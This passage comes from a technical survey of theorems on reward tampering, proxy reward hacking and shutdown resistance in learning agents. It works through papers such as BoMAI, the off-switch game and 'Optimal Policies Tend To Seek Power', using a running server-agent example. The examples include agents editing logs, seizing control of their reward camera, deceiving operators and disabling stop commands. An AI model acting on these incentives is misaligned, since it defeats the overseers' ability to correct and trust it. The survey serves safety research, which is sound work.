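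The number of corrupt states matters more than the number of reports. If all the customer reports pass through one archive that the agent can edit, a single edit corrupts the evidence in all three states, and the majority is wrong. The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions cannot change the corruption function. Everitt and colleagues list both as open problems.

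Some ways of teaching an agent meet the condition more easily than others. Stories can be told almost anywhere and can describe any situation, and people can give careful evaluations from a laboratory where the signal is known to be sound. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from a person's actions, is a borderline case because the agent sees those actions only in its current state. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent always sees the person trying to stay in a certain state. The agent would see the same thing whether the person prefers that state or the agent misreads the person whenever it is there. If the agent thinks the first explanation is more likely, it stays there forever, and if it is wrong, its regret is as high as possible.

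### Choosing at random among good options

When no second source of evidence exists, an agent can still reduce its exposure by not insisting on the best-looking state. The quantilizing agent in Everitt and colleagues' paper visits every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. If most high readings are genuine, it will probably pick a genuine one. Under the same assumptions that failed to protect ordinary learners, its average regret per step is at most

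$$1-\Big(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\Big)^2$$

This is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt and 0.36 when one in 25 is. Unlike with cross-checking, the loss does not shrink over time. At the best threshold for one corrupt state in a thousand, the agent could land in the corrupt state in about 3 percent of runs and would then stay there permanently.

In the grid experiment with four goal tiles, quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 points of intended reward, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning. With a single goal tile, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. Most tiles in the grid were worth only 0.1, so the theorem's assumption that high rewards are plentiful did not hold. The method works to the extent that good options outnumber false ones, and a designer may not know whether they do.

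### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to remove the most dangerous motive for tampering. An agent that maximizes long-term reward could gain by taking control of whatever or whoever supplies it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes how this would happen with AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable hypothesis about the world. One of those hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so it would probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some policy could then seize control of the key, AIXI would find and carry out that policy.

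Their alternative, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator responds by typing text and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes reward only for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. By the time the agent's words can affect the outside world, its rewards for the episode are already fixed, so gaining power outside the room cannot raise them.

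In some episodes a mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead of the agent. The more the agent expects to learn from this, the more likely it is to happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the mentor taking over goes to zero and that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses the agent considers (realizability).

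The proof also gives an explicit but weak limit on the use of the mentor. If the probability that the mentor acts in each episode is squared, the sum over all episodes is at most a constant times the prior's entropy (a measure of initial uncertainty), divided by the prior probability of the true environment and mentor policy. With a million equally likely environments, a million equally likely mentor policies and a constant of 1, the limit is about 28 trillion, so the mentor could act in all of the first 28 trillion episodes without contradicting the theorem.

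Even in a sealed room, the agent might believe that its reward is the number in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator types. It could then try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that later alters the memory. As long as nobody has altered the memory, both hypotheses fit the data equally well. Cohen and colleagues address this by penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict what happens within an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a hypothesis's prior weight by β, so with β = 0.1 a hypothesis that needs three more cells starts with a thousandth of the weight. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the current episode's reward must track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than tracking one room.

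The proof relies on this intuition by assuming that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the truth does. If that holds and nobody has tampered with the computer, then by the theorem, the probability that the agent always plans with a harmless hypothesis from some episode onward goes to 1 as β goes to zero. The support for the memory assumption is modest. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, Cohen and colleagues found that those for larger environments used more memory.

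The theorem does not give a date by which the agent becomes harmless, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons for optimism about the period before then. They expect the agent to learn early, from the mentor's episodes, that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also call the algorithm "wildly intractable" because it has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

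Even in the limit, the agent may mislead the operator, because it earns reward for convincing answers, and these are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues accept this because people can correct a harmless but deceptive system by trial and error, for example by asking it for the best argument against its previous answer. They worry more that the agent could threaten damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, although the operator could defeat most such threats by doing nothing after leaving. The result therefore limits what the agent will do to get observed reward, but it doesn't bound regret in intended reward.

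### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

Two of the three researchers later argued that, without special precautions, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably tamper with its reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that learns its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

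Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well, that reward is the number on the box and that reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test these by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the box hypothesis is false. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody ever interferes.

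The argument rests on six assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than what it gives up by testing. It does not start with an overwhelming bias toward the box hypothesis. It gives up little by testing. It has some sequence of actions available that would give it lasting control over its reward. Finally, a sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents, including people, in any winnable contest. If all six hold, Cohen expects the agent to use all the energy it can get to protect its reward, leaving none for purposes such as growing food. The researchers wrote in The Decoder that deploying such an agent would likely be incompatible with human survival.

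The assumption about bias is the easiest to dispute. Cohen agrees that it fails for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than any hypothesis that includes a computer on planet Earth. For an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers, however, the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. Designers could put paper in front of the camera during training and mark those rewards as invalid, but the agent could then hypothesize that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody has marked it invalid. Cohen thinks enough of this training might make the camera hypothesis too complicated to take seriously, and would like researchers to test this.

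Another objection is that training does not give an agent a desire for reward. The researcher Alex Turner argues that reward selects among policies but is not the optimization target, so the resulting policy may pursue something else. *Reward Function Design* adds that in a common type of system, the agent judges its plans with a learned estimate of value instead of the reward function itself, and the two can diverge in new situations. Cohen replies that an agent able to take on new tasks must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and can then interfere with that observation. The dispute matters less for an agent with a proven bound on observed regret, because the bound applies whatever the agent wants. If the edit is available and the bound is 0.02, the server agent edits the log in at least 60 percent of runs.

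A designer can also change what the agent maximizes. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose "current-RF optimization", in which the agent judges every future outcome by its current reward function. The agent gains nothing by rewriting that function, because the current function gives no credit for reward that a different function would assign. This does not by itself protect the server agent's log. If the current function takes its input from the log, it still gives full reward for a false entry.

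The sealed room undermines the assumption that lasting control is possible, since the agent cares only about rewards that arrive before the door opens. A short horizon also means that each test uses up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Cross-checking instead needs a report that the agent cannot intercept. Everitt and colleagues assume that enough such reports exist, while Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider an agent capable enough to take over any physical channel.

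### Testing a proof with two worlds

One way to find which assumption a bound on intended regret depends on is to look for a pair of worlds that would break the theorem. For example, an agent might choose between two maintenance routines, A and B, while its log shows 1 whatever it does. In one world, A keeps the servers at 95 percent and B lets them fall to 20 percent. In the other, the effects are reversed. If the agent has no other evidence, it must behave the same way in both worlds. If it uses A for a share x of the discounted time, its normalized regret is 0.75(1−x) in the first world and 0.75x in the second, so it is at least 0.375 in one of them.

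A theorem that guarantees 0.02 in every world it covers must therefore either exclude one of these two or assume the agent has evidence that tells them apart. That evidence might be a state where the log is certainly accurate, or customer reports from enough independent sources. The owners then have to check whether the agent's permissions let it edit those sources too, because if it can edit both the customer reports and the log, the two worlds look the same again.

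A theorem that bounds only the average over a prior can guarantee 0.02 without any such evidence, but only if the prior gives one of the two worlds a weight of less than about 2.7 percent. The owners should ask what justifies that weight.

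## When the guarantee is about an imperfect substitute for the goal

An agent that never tampers with its reward channel can still do harm if the reward function is wrong in some cases. The owners of the servers cannot check every answer their machines give, so they might use software to estimate the reward from response times and success codes. A theorem about the agent then bounds its regret under this estimate, which is called a proxy reward. The size and location of the proxy's errors determine what the bound implies for intended regret.

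### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose the proxy and the intended reward differ by at most e in every state and for every action. A policy's normalized score is a weighted average of its rewards, so its two scores also differ by at most e. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward therefore loses at most 2e. Their argument extends easily to an agent that is only close to optimal. Let J be the normalized score in intended reward, Ĵ the score in the proxy, π* the best policy by intended reward and π the agent's policy. Then

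$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big]$$

The first and last brackets are at most e each. The middle one is at most the agent's proxy regret ρ, because π* cannot score higher in the proxy than the proxy's best policy. Intended regret is therefore at most ρ + 2e.

If proxy regret is at most ρ = 0.02 and the proxy is off by at most e = 0.01, intended regret is at most ρ + 2e = 0.04. The limit on the chance that the agent's first step is an act with a gap of 0.5 then rises from 4 to 8 percent. The full loss of 2e occurs when the proxy is e too low for the best option and e too high for another. For example, if two maintenance routines are worth 0.95 and 0.93 but both have a proxy score of 0.94, an agent with no proxy regret may choose the worse one.

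Further learning reduces the proxy regret ρ but not the proxy's error e. To keep the chance of deleting the only backup below 1 percent, the owners needed a normalized regret of about 0.0003. Even an agent with zero proxy regret meets that target only if the proxy is accurate to within about 0.00017 in every state.

The size of e means little unless it is compared with the harmful act's gap. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, which can happen when all policies score almost the same. If every policy earns between 0.500 and 0.502, an error of 0.002 can reverse the whole ranking. The agent then picks the worst available policy, although its intended regret is only 0.002. In general, the transferred bound cannot exclude an act whose gap is 2e or less.

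### Errors that are small only on average

Designers seldom know a reward function's largest error. More often, they test the function on records of past behavior and report the average error. Suppose the servers have a static mode in which they answer every request with a blank page and a success code. The proxy counts success codes, so static mode has a proxy reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. If the operators used this mode in one of every 10,000 recorded steps and the proxy has no error in the others, its average error is 0.0001.

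An agent with zero proxy regret switches to static mode at the first step and stays there. If the best policy earns 0.95, the agent's intended regret is the maximum, 0.95. The agent has not tampered with anything, since static mode is an ordinary setting with the wrong reward.

The transfer argument still works if we allow for how differently the agent behaves from the people in the records. Let C be the largest factor by which a policy visits any state more often than the records do. The average error along that policy's path is then at most C times the average error in the records. For an agent that stays in static mode, C is 10,000, so the bound on the error is 1, which excludes nothing. To guarantee an error below 0.02 in a state this rare, the owners would need an average error below 0.000002. If a state never occurs in the records, no average error is small enough.

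Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulator with the same problem. A few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers, and the intended reward is a short total commute. The proxy is average speed, a sensible choice because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. But an agent that maximizes average speed uses its cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

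### Whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy can differ from the intended reward and still never lead an optimizer astray. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

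A proxy reward and the intended reward are unhackable if no change from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy score J₁ while lowering the intended score J₂. Two uninteresting kinds of proxy are always unhackable: a trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same score, and an equivalent one, which ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The intended reward is one point per clean room, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean or leave each room, it has eight possible policies. The proxy is unhackable over these policies because any policy with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms, which makes up for any loss in the kitchen.

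The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, it scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the intended reward. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the intended reward. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the intended reward.

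Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens with every imperfect proxy when the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy along with all small changes to that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, every unhackable proxy is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The proof uses the fact that a policy's score is a weighted sum of its visit counts, the discounted numbers of times it takes each action in each state. Unless two nontrivial reward functions rank policies identically, some small change in these counts raises one score and lowers the other.

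The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered. A bound on proxy regret leaves the agent with all policies within ρ of the best proxy score, and for any ρ above zero this set also contains an open set. But the theorem does not establish how much intended reward can be lost under a hackable proxy. If the proxy score is within e of the intended score for every policy, a change that raises the proxy score can lower the intended score by at most 2e. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

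Finite sets of policies allow more unhackable proxies. The second theorem of Skalse and colleagues, as corrected in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), guarantees that for any intended reward, a finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The original version lacked this condition and fails for two policies, because a proxy that tells them apart either ranks them correctly or reverses them. The proof finds a suitable proxy by gradually turning the intended reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the reward function at the first tie is unhackable.

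An agent can have high regret under the intended reward even when its proxy is unhackable. A robot that cleans only the attic and the bedroom has zero regret under the two-room proxy but misses a third of the intended reward. Checking that a proxy is unhackable can also make the proxy unnecessary. If an owner limits the server agent to five tested scripts, the check requires knowing how the scripts rank in intended reward, and an owner who knows that could run the best one.

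### Errors in the agent's model of the world

Some agents plan in a world model, a simulation of how the environment responds to their actions. Such an agent can be wrong about what its actions will do even if its reward function is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition of hackability to this case. Two world models are exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the first model and lower in the second. On any policy set that contains an open set, two world models are exploitable unless one is trivial or the two are equivalent.

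For finite policy sets, the paper has no counterpart to the reassuring theorem about proxies. But its counterexample consists of three policies with the same ranking in every possible world model, so no model error could mislead an agent choosing among them. It is still unknown which finite sets allow an imperfect but unexploitable model.

The loss from a model error depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose an environment has a good state that gives one point per step and a trap that gives none. In reality, action A always stays in the good state, while action B falls into the trap with probability 0.01. The world model swaps A and B, so it misplaces only 1 percent of the probability at each step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that plans perfectly in this model chooses B. The model predicts 100 points, but the agent gets about 50 on average. An error of 0.01 in the reward function could have reduced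 the total by at most 2 points out of 100, because reward errors do not change which states a given policy reaches.

The paper turns this into a "safe horizon", using Lobel and Parr's bound. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action, and let ε be a tolerance in points. If the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

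then no two policies can be more than ε apart in one order in the model and more than ε apart in the opposite order in reality. For a tolerance of 1 point and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To extend it to 100 steps, the designers would have to bring δ down to about 0.0001.

### Staying close to a policy with known results

The proxy failed in static mode because the agent went where the records were thin. A designer can limit this damage by keeping the agent close to a policy whose results people already know. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the intended reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In their terms, reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimizes the proxy earns less intended reward than the base policy. For a policy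 π and a base policy b, they prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(b)}{\sigma}\ge\frac1r\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(b)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the intended and proxy rewards under the base policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the visits of the two policies differ. To calculate it, take the ratio of π's visits to b's visits for each state and action, average this ratio over π's visits and subtract 1.

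A high correlation protects people only while the agent stays near the base policy. If r is 0.98, χ² is 0.5 and the policy raises the proxy by half a standard deviation, the theorem guarantees that intended reward rises by at least 0.37 standard deviations. Now suppose the operators serve as the base policy and rewards outside static mode average 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The proxy's correlation with intended reward is again about 0.98, but an agent that stays in static mode has a χ² of 9,999. The theorem then allows intended reward to fall by up to 0.92, and the actual fall is 0.90.

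The designer can use the theorem by subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy score during training. Choosing the right penalty requires an estimate of r, which depends on the intended reward, and that reward may be impossible to observe. The theorem also gives no guarantee if the agent does something the base policy never does, and it cannot rule out harm that the base policy causes.

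Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in several simulators. The alternative in the table uses another measure of difference, penalizing the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Small changes in these probabilities can lead to very different states over time, as when slightly lower insulin doses push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The figures are intended rewards, so higher is better, and each trained agent's figure is the median of five training runs.

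| What the agent optimized | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

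In all four cases, optimizing the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy, while adding the χ² penalty did better. In glucose control, the penalized agent closed about 86 percent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the intended reward, but in the pandemic simulator it closed only 11 percent. These results are somewhat optimistic because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the most intended reward. A designer who cannot observe that reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

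Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. If G is the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations, the gain in intended reward is at least

$$rG-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}$$

standard deviations. In the example with a modest change of policy, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.37 to 0.39. For static mode it gives a fall of 0.90, exactly what happens, because that error is the most damaging one the correlation allows. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method across five environments. Their agent still has no protection in states that the reference policy never visits, where the worst reward can be arbitrarily low.

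### Rare and extreme errors

Developers of language models commonly train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then train the language model to score highly on it. To keep the result close to the original model, they penalize the KL divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where Q is the original distribution of responses and P the new one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential.

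For example, suppose the original model's responses have an error above x with probability 1/x³. An error above a million then has a chance of one in 10¹⁸. A new policy could produce such responses once in every 100,000 responses and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least 10 points to the average proxy reward, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.0003. If the threshold is raised and the policy exceeds it proportionally less often, the 10-point gain remains while the divergence shrinks toward zero. People are no better off, because almost every response is as good or bad as before.

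If the chance of an error above x were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same trick would require a KL divergence of about 10. The χ² measure is much more sensitive to rare events, and in the heavy-tailed example it is about 100 million. Even a weak χ² penalty would therefore make this policy unattractive. Kwa and colleagues note that applying the KL penalty to visited states instead of actions does not remove the problem.

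They name it after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's true quality, quality can rise without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. In practice, however, errors don't seem to be independent of quality.

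Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, both small and old by 2026 standards. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1 percent of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the reward by only 0.026. A larger search could still find more extreme strings.

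Capping the reward removes heavy tails by definition, and many regret theorems already assume rewards between 0 and 1. A cap doesn't help with static mode, where the error is only 1. It can also introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

A designer can also stop training before the agent exploits the proxy's errors. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) found that optimizing an imperfect proxy often improves performance on the true goal up to a critical point, after which performance declines. The paper derives a stopping rule that provably avoids this decline and gives regret bounds for the rule.

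### Repairing the proxy

Caps, penalties and early stopping all leave the proxy's errors in place. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) add a correction to the designer's proxy, learned from people's preferences. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward function and ask a person to compare its behavior with that of a reference policy. If the original proxy ranked the two behaviors correctly, the method discourages any change to their rewards. If it ranked them wrongly, the method tends to lower the worse behavior's reward and leave the better one's reward unchanged.

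In the first round of the server example, the person would see static mode next to ordinary maintenance and notice the blank pages at once. The search is efficient because the agent leads the designers to the errors that matter. But the agent has to exploit an error before anyone corrects it, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous with real servers if the damage is permanent.

One version of the method compares other pairs of policies when comparing them would give more information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this version's total intended regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds T. The theorem assumes that the total reward of a course of events is a linear function of known features, and that a person prefers one course of events to another with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where d is the difference in total reward.

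The constants in the bound can be enormous. One of them, κ, is the largest value of $2+e^x+e^{-x}$, where x ranges over the total rewards that the assumptions allow. If total rewards can reach 10, κ is about 22,000. It is this large because people almost always choose a much better option, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. Ignoring all other factors, the permitted loss falls below 1 point a round only after about 480 million rounds.

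Choosing the most informative pairs is intractable in complex environments, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a simpler version, which this regret bound does not cover. They prove separately that if this version's trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers based on regret, but the simulated people in the experiments gave noisy answers based on total reward.

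The experiments used the same four tasks as the table, with three runs of each method. By the end, agents trained on the repaired proxy matched or beat every alternative that learned from preferences or stayed close to the reference policy, and they outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. In glucose control, though, results eventually got worse when agents trained on the repaired proxy for longer than they had during the repairs.

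## Whether resisting shutdown costs the agent score

An agent with an accurate reward function and an accurate log may still refuse to stop. The safety argument that Byrnes doubted assumes that seizing the off switch lowers the agent's score, but under the most common way of counting reward, it raises the score.

### The price of obeying

Suppose the server agent earns 1 point a step with γ = 0.99, so continuing to run is worth 100 points. Its operators send a stop command. If the agent obeys, it earns nothing more. If it disables the program that receives the command, it loses 5 points but keeps the other 95. Obeying therefore has an action gap of 95, and resisting has a gap of zero. If we divide regret by the gap as before, a normalized regret bound of 0.02 limits the chance that the agent obeys to 2/95, or about 2 percent, which almost guarantees that it resists.

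Now suppose the agent earns −0.1 points a step, perhaps because the reward only counts failures. Continuing to run is worth −10, and shutdown is still worth 0. A low-regret agent would now try to get shut down, even if doing so lost it as much as 10 points, for instance by causing faults until the operators step in.

The two reward functions differ only by a constant 1.1 points per step. Adding a constant to every reward usually doesn't change how policies rank, because it raises every policy's score by the same amount. Shutdown is an exception because the agent receives no rewards afterwards. Subtracting 1.1 from each reward lowers the score for continuing to run by 110 points but doesn't change the score for stopping.

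In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove that an AIXI-style agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and chooses it if rewards are always negative. They allow the agent's model to give the possible next observations a total probability below 1, and interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, after which it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. For an agent that maximizes value, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. This dependence on the sign of the rewards disappears if the designers model death explicitly and shift its reward along with the others.

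Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could act as a tripwire, since an agent would destroy itself once it became clever enough to do so. They concede that an agent looking for a way to die is also dangerous. They also prove that an agent learning from experience grows more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk. The agent can never observe its own death, which is the only event that would prove it wrong.

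Whether the server agent's value after shutdown is 0 depends on what we count. Its observed reward ends when it stops, but its intended reward is the share of requests that the servers answer, and they can keep answering without it. If the operators take over and keep that share at 97 percent, obeying the shutdown command is worth 97 points of intended reward and blocking it is worth 95. Obeying is then optimal, but blocking scores only 2 points less, so a normalized regret of 0.02 doesn't rule it out.

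The owners could also give the agent a fixed number of points for stopping. Any number between 95 and 100 makes the agent obey a shutdown command without trying to provoke one. But this range is only as wide as the number of points the agent loses by blocking a command, and it shifts with the condition of the servers. If continuing to run is worth only 90 points because the hardware is old, giving the agent 97 points for stopping makes it try to get itself shut down.

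### What most reward functions favor

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study how often it is optimal to avoid shutdown when the reward function is unspecified. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can end up either switched off or in one of three other states where it can stay. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and in 18 of them the highest reward lies outside the off state. With a thousand alternatives, shutdown is best in only 1 of every 1,001 cases. In this sense, "most" reward functions favor staying on. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state while survival leads to thousands of others, so most reward functions make it optimal not to die at once.

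The result for average reward requires little more than several states where the agent could stay. Turner and colleagues have another result that holds at every discount rate, but it requires the options left after one action to include an exact copy of the options left after the other. Few realistic environments meet this condition.

The count weights every reassignment equally, although designers do not pick rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It also ignores the size of the gap, so a reward function where surviving adds a thousandth of a point counts as much as one where it adds 95 points. An owner who knows the reward function learns more by calculating the gap directly.

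A common reply, which Turner himself came to stress, is that trained policies are not optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli write that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward, and they extend the result to many other kinds of decision-maker. Turner raises a further doubt in *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he argues that agents need not pursue reward. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to recover the conclusion by assuming that training gives the agent some goal. Many goals fit the training rewards equally well, and the paper shows that one can redirect the agent away from shutdown in a new situation without changing any reward it received in training.

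Philosophers disagree about how much these theorems predict. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that none of them proves a claim strong enough to support the case for existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that they contain an important truth, but will probably predict behavior better where agents have a chance at near-absolute power.

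As with tampering, these doubts matter less once there is a regret bound. If obeying a shutdown command scores 95 points less than the best action, an agent that meets the bound will rarely obey, whatever its goals.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong leave the reward unchanged and try to prevent interruptions from affecting what the agent learns. Suppose the server agent can install an update by a quick method worth 10 points or a slow one worth 8. Operators interrupt the quick method half the time, and an interrupted installation earns nothing. An agent that averages its actual results values the quick method at 5 points and switches to the slow one, so it has learned to avoid interruption. Q-learning values each situation by the best action available there, even if the agent then does something else. If an interruption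 only overrides the agent's choice of action, Q-learning still values the quick method at 10, and the agent keeps using it.

This learner has high regret by the ordinary measure. It averages 5 points while the best policy gets 8, so a regret bound that treats interruptions as part of the environment would rule it out. A guarantee for this kind of learner has to compare it with the best policy in a world where nobody interrupts.

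Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the approach also requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal. Once the agent's model includes the signal, being switched off becomes another consequence of choosing the quick method, so the agent has a reason to avoid it.

### Deferring to an owner who knows more

A stop command can also tell an agent something about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model this in *The Off-Switch Game*. An agent is considering an action whose value u to its owner is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for 0 points, or propose the action and wait. An owner who knows u approves only if u is positive, so waiting is worth

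$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0)$$

which is at least as good as either alternative.

Suppose a restart is worth 10 points with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Restarting at once earns 4 points on average. Waiting for the owner earns 8, because the owner vetoes the bad restarts. Bypassing the owner therefore scores 4 points less on average than waiting, so a bound on intended regret limits resistance in this case.

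As the agent learns, it loses less by bypassing the owner. Once it is 99 percent sure that the restart is good, it loses only 0.2 points on average. Ignoring a veto still loses 20 points if the owner never errs. If the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however, the agent still puts the chance that the restart is good at about 92 percent after a veto, and going ahead is worth 7.5 points on average. Low regret then requires the agent to ignore the veto. With its original uncertainty, the agent would have done better to obey the same fallible veto.

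Deference can also fail when the agent and its owner have different information. If the agent's diagnostics show that a restart is certainly worth 10 points, but the owner sees only an alarming error message and would veto it, the agent scores nothing by waiting. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the human more information, or the agent less, can make the agent less willing to wait. This can happen because the human learns something from the agent's decision to wait, and extra information changes how the human interprets that decision.

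Hudson objects that the game assumes the agent is already trying to maximize its owner's utility, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. Even if that problem were solved, the agent would defer only while the owner's answer was useful evidence. An owner who wants the agent to obey even mistaken commands has to make it value obedience for its own sake.

### Ranking obedience above the task

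In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent "corrigible" if it shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor causes the request, passes these traits on to any agent it creates, and otherwise pursues its goal. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can ensure all of these properties across a certain class of environments. Every environment in the class offers one action that switches the agent off, after which it earns 0 points forever, and another that permanently replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. The class also contains catastrophic states whose proxy reward is positive.

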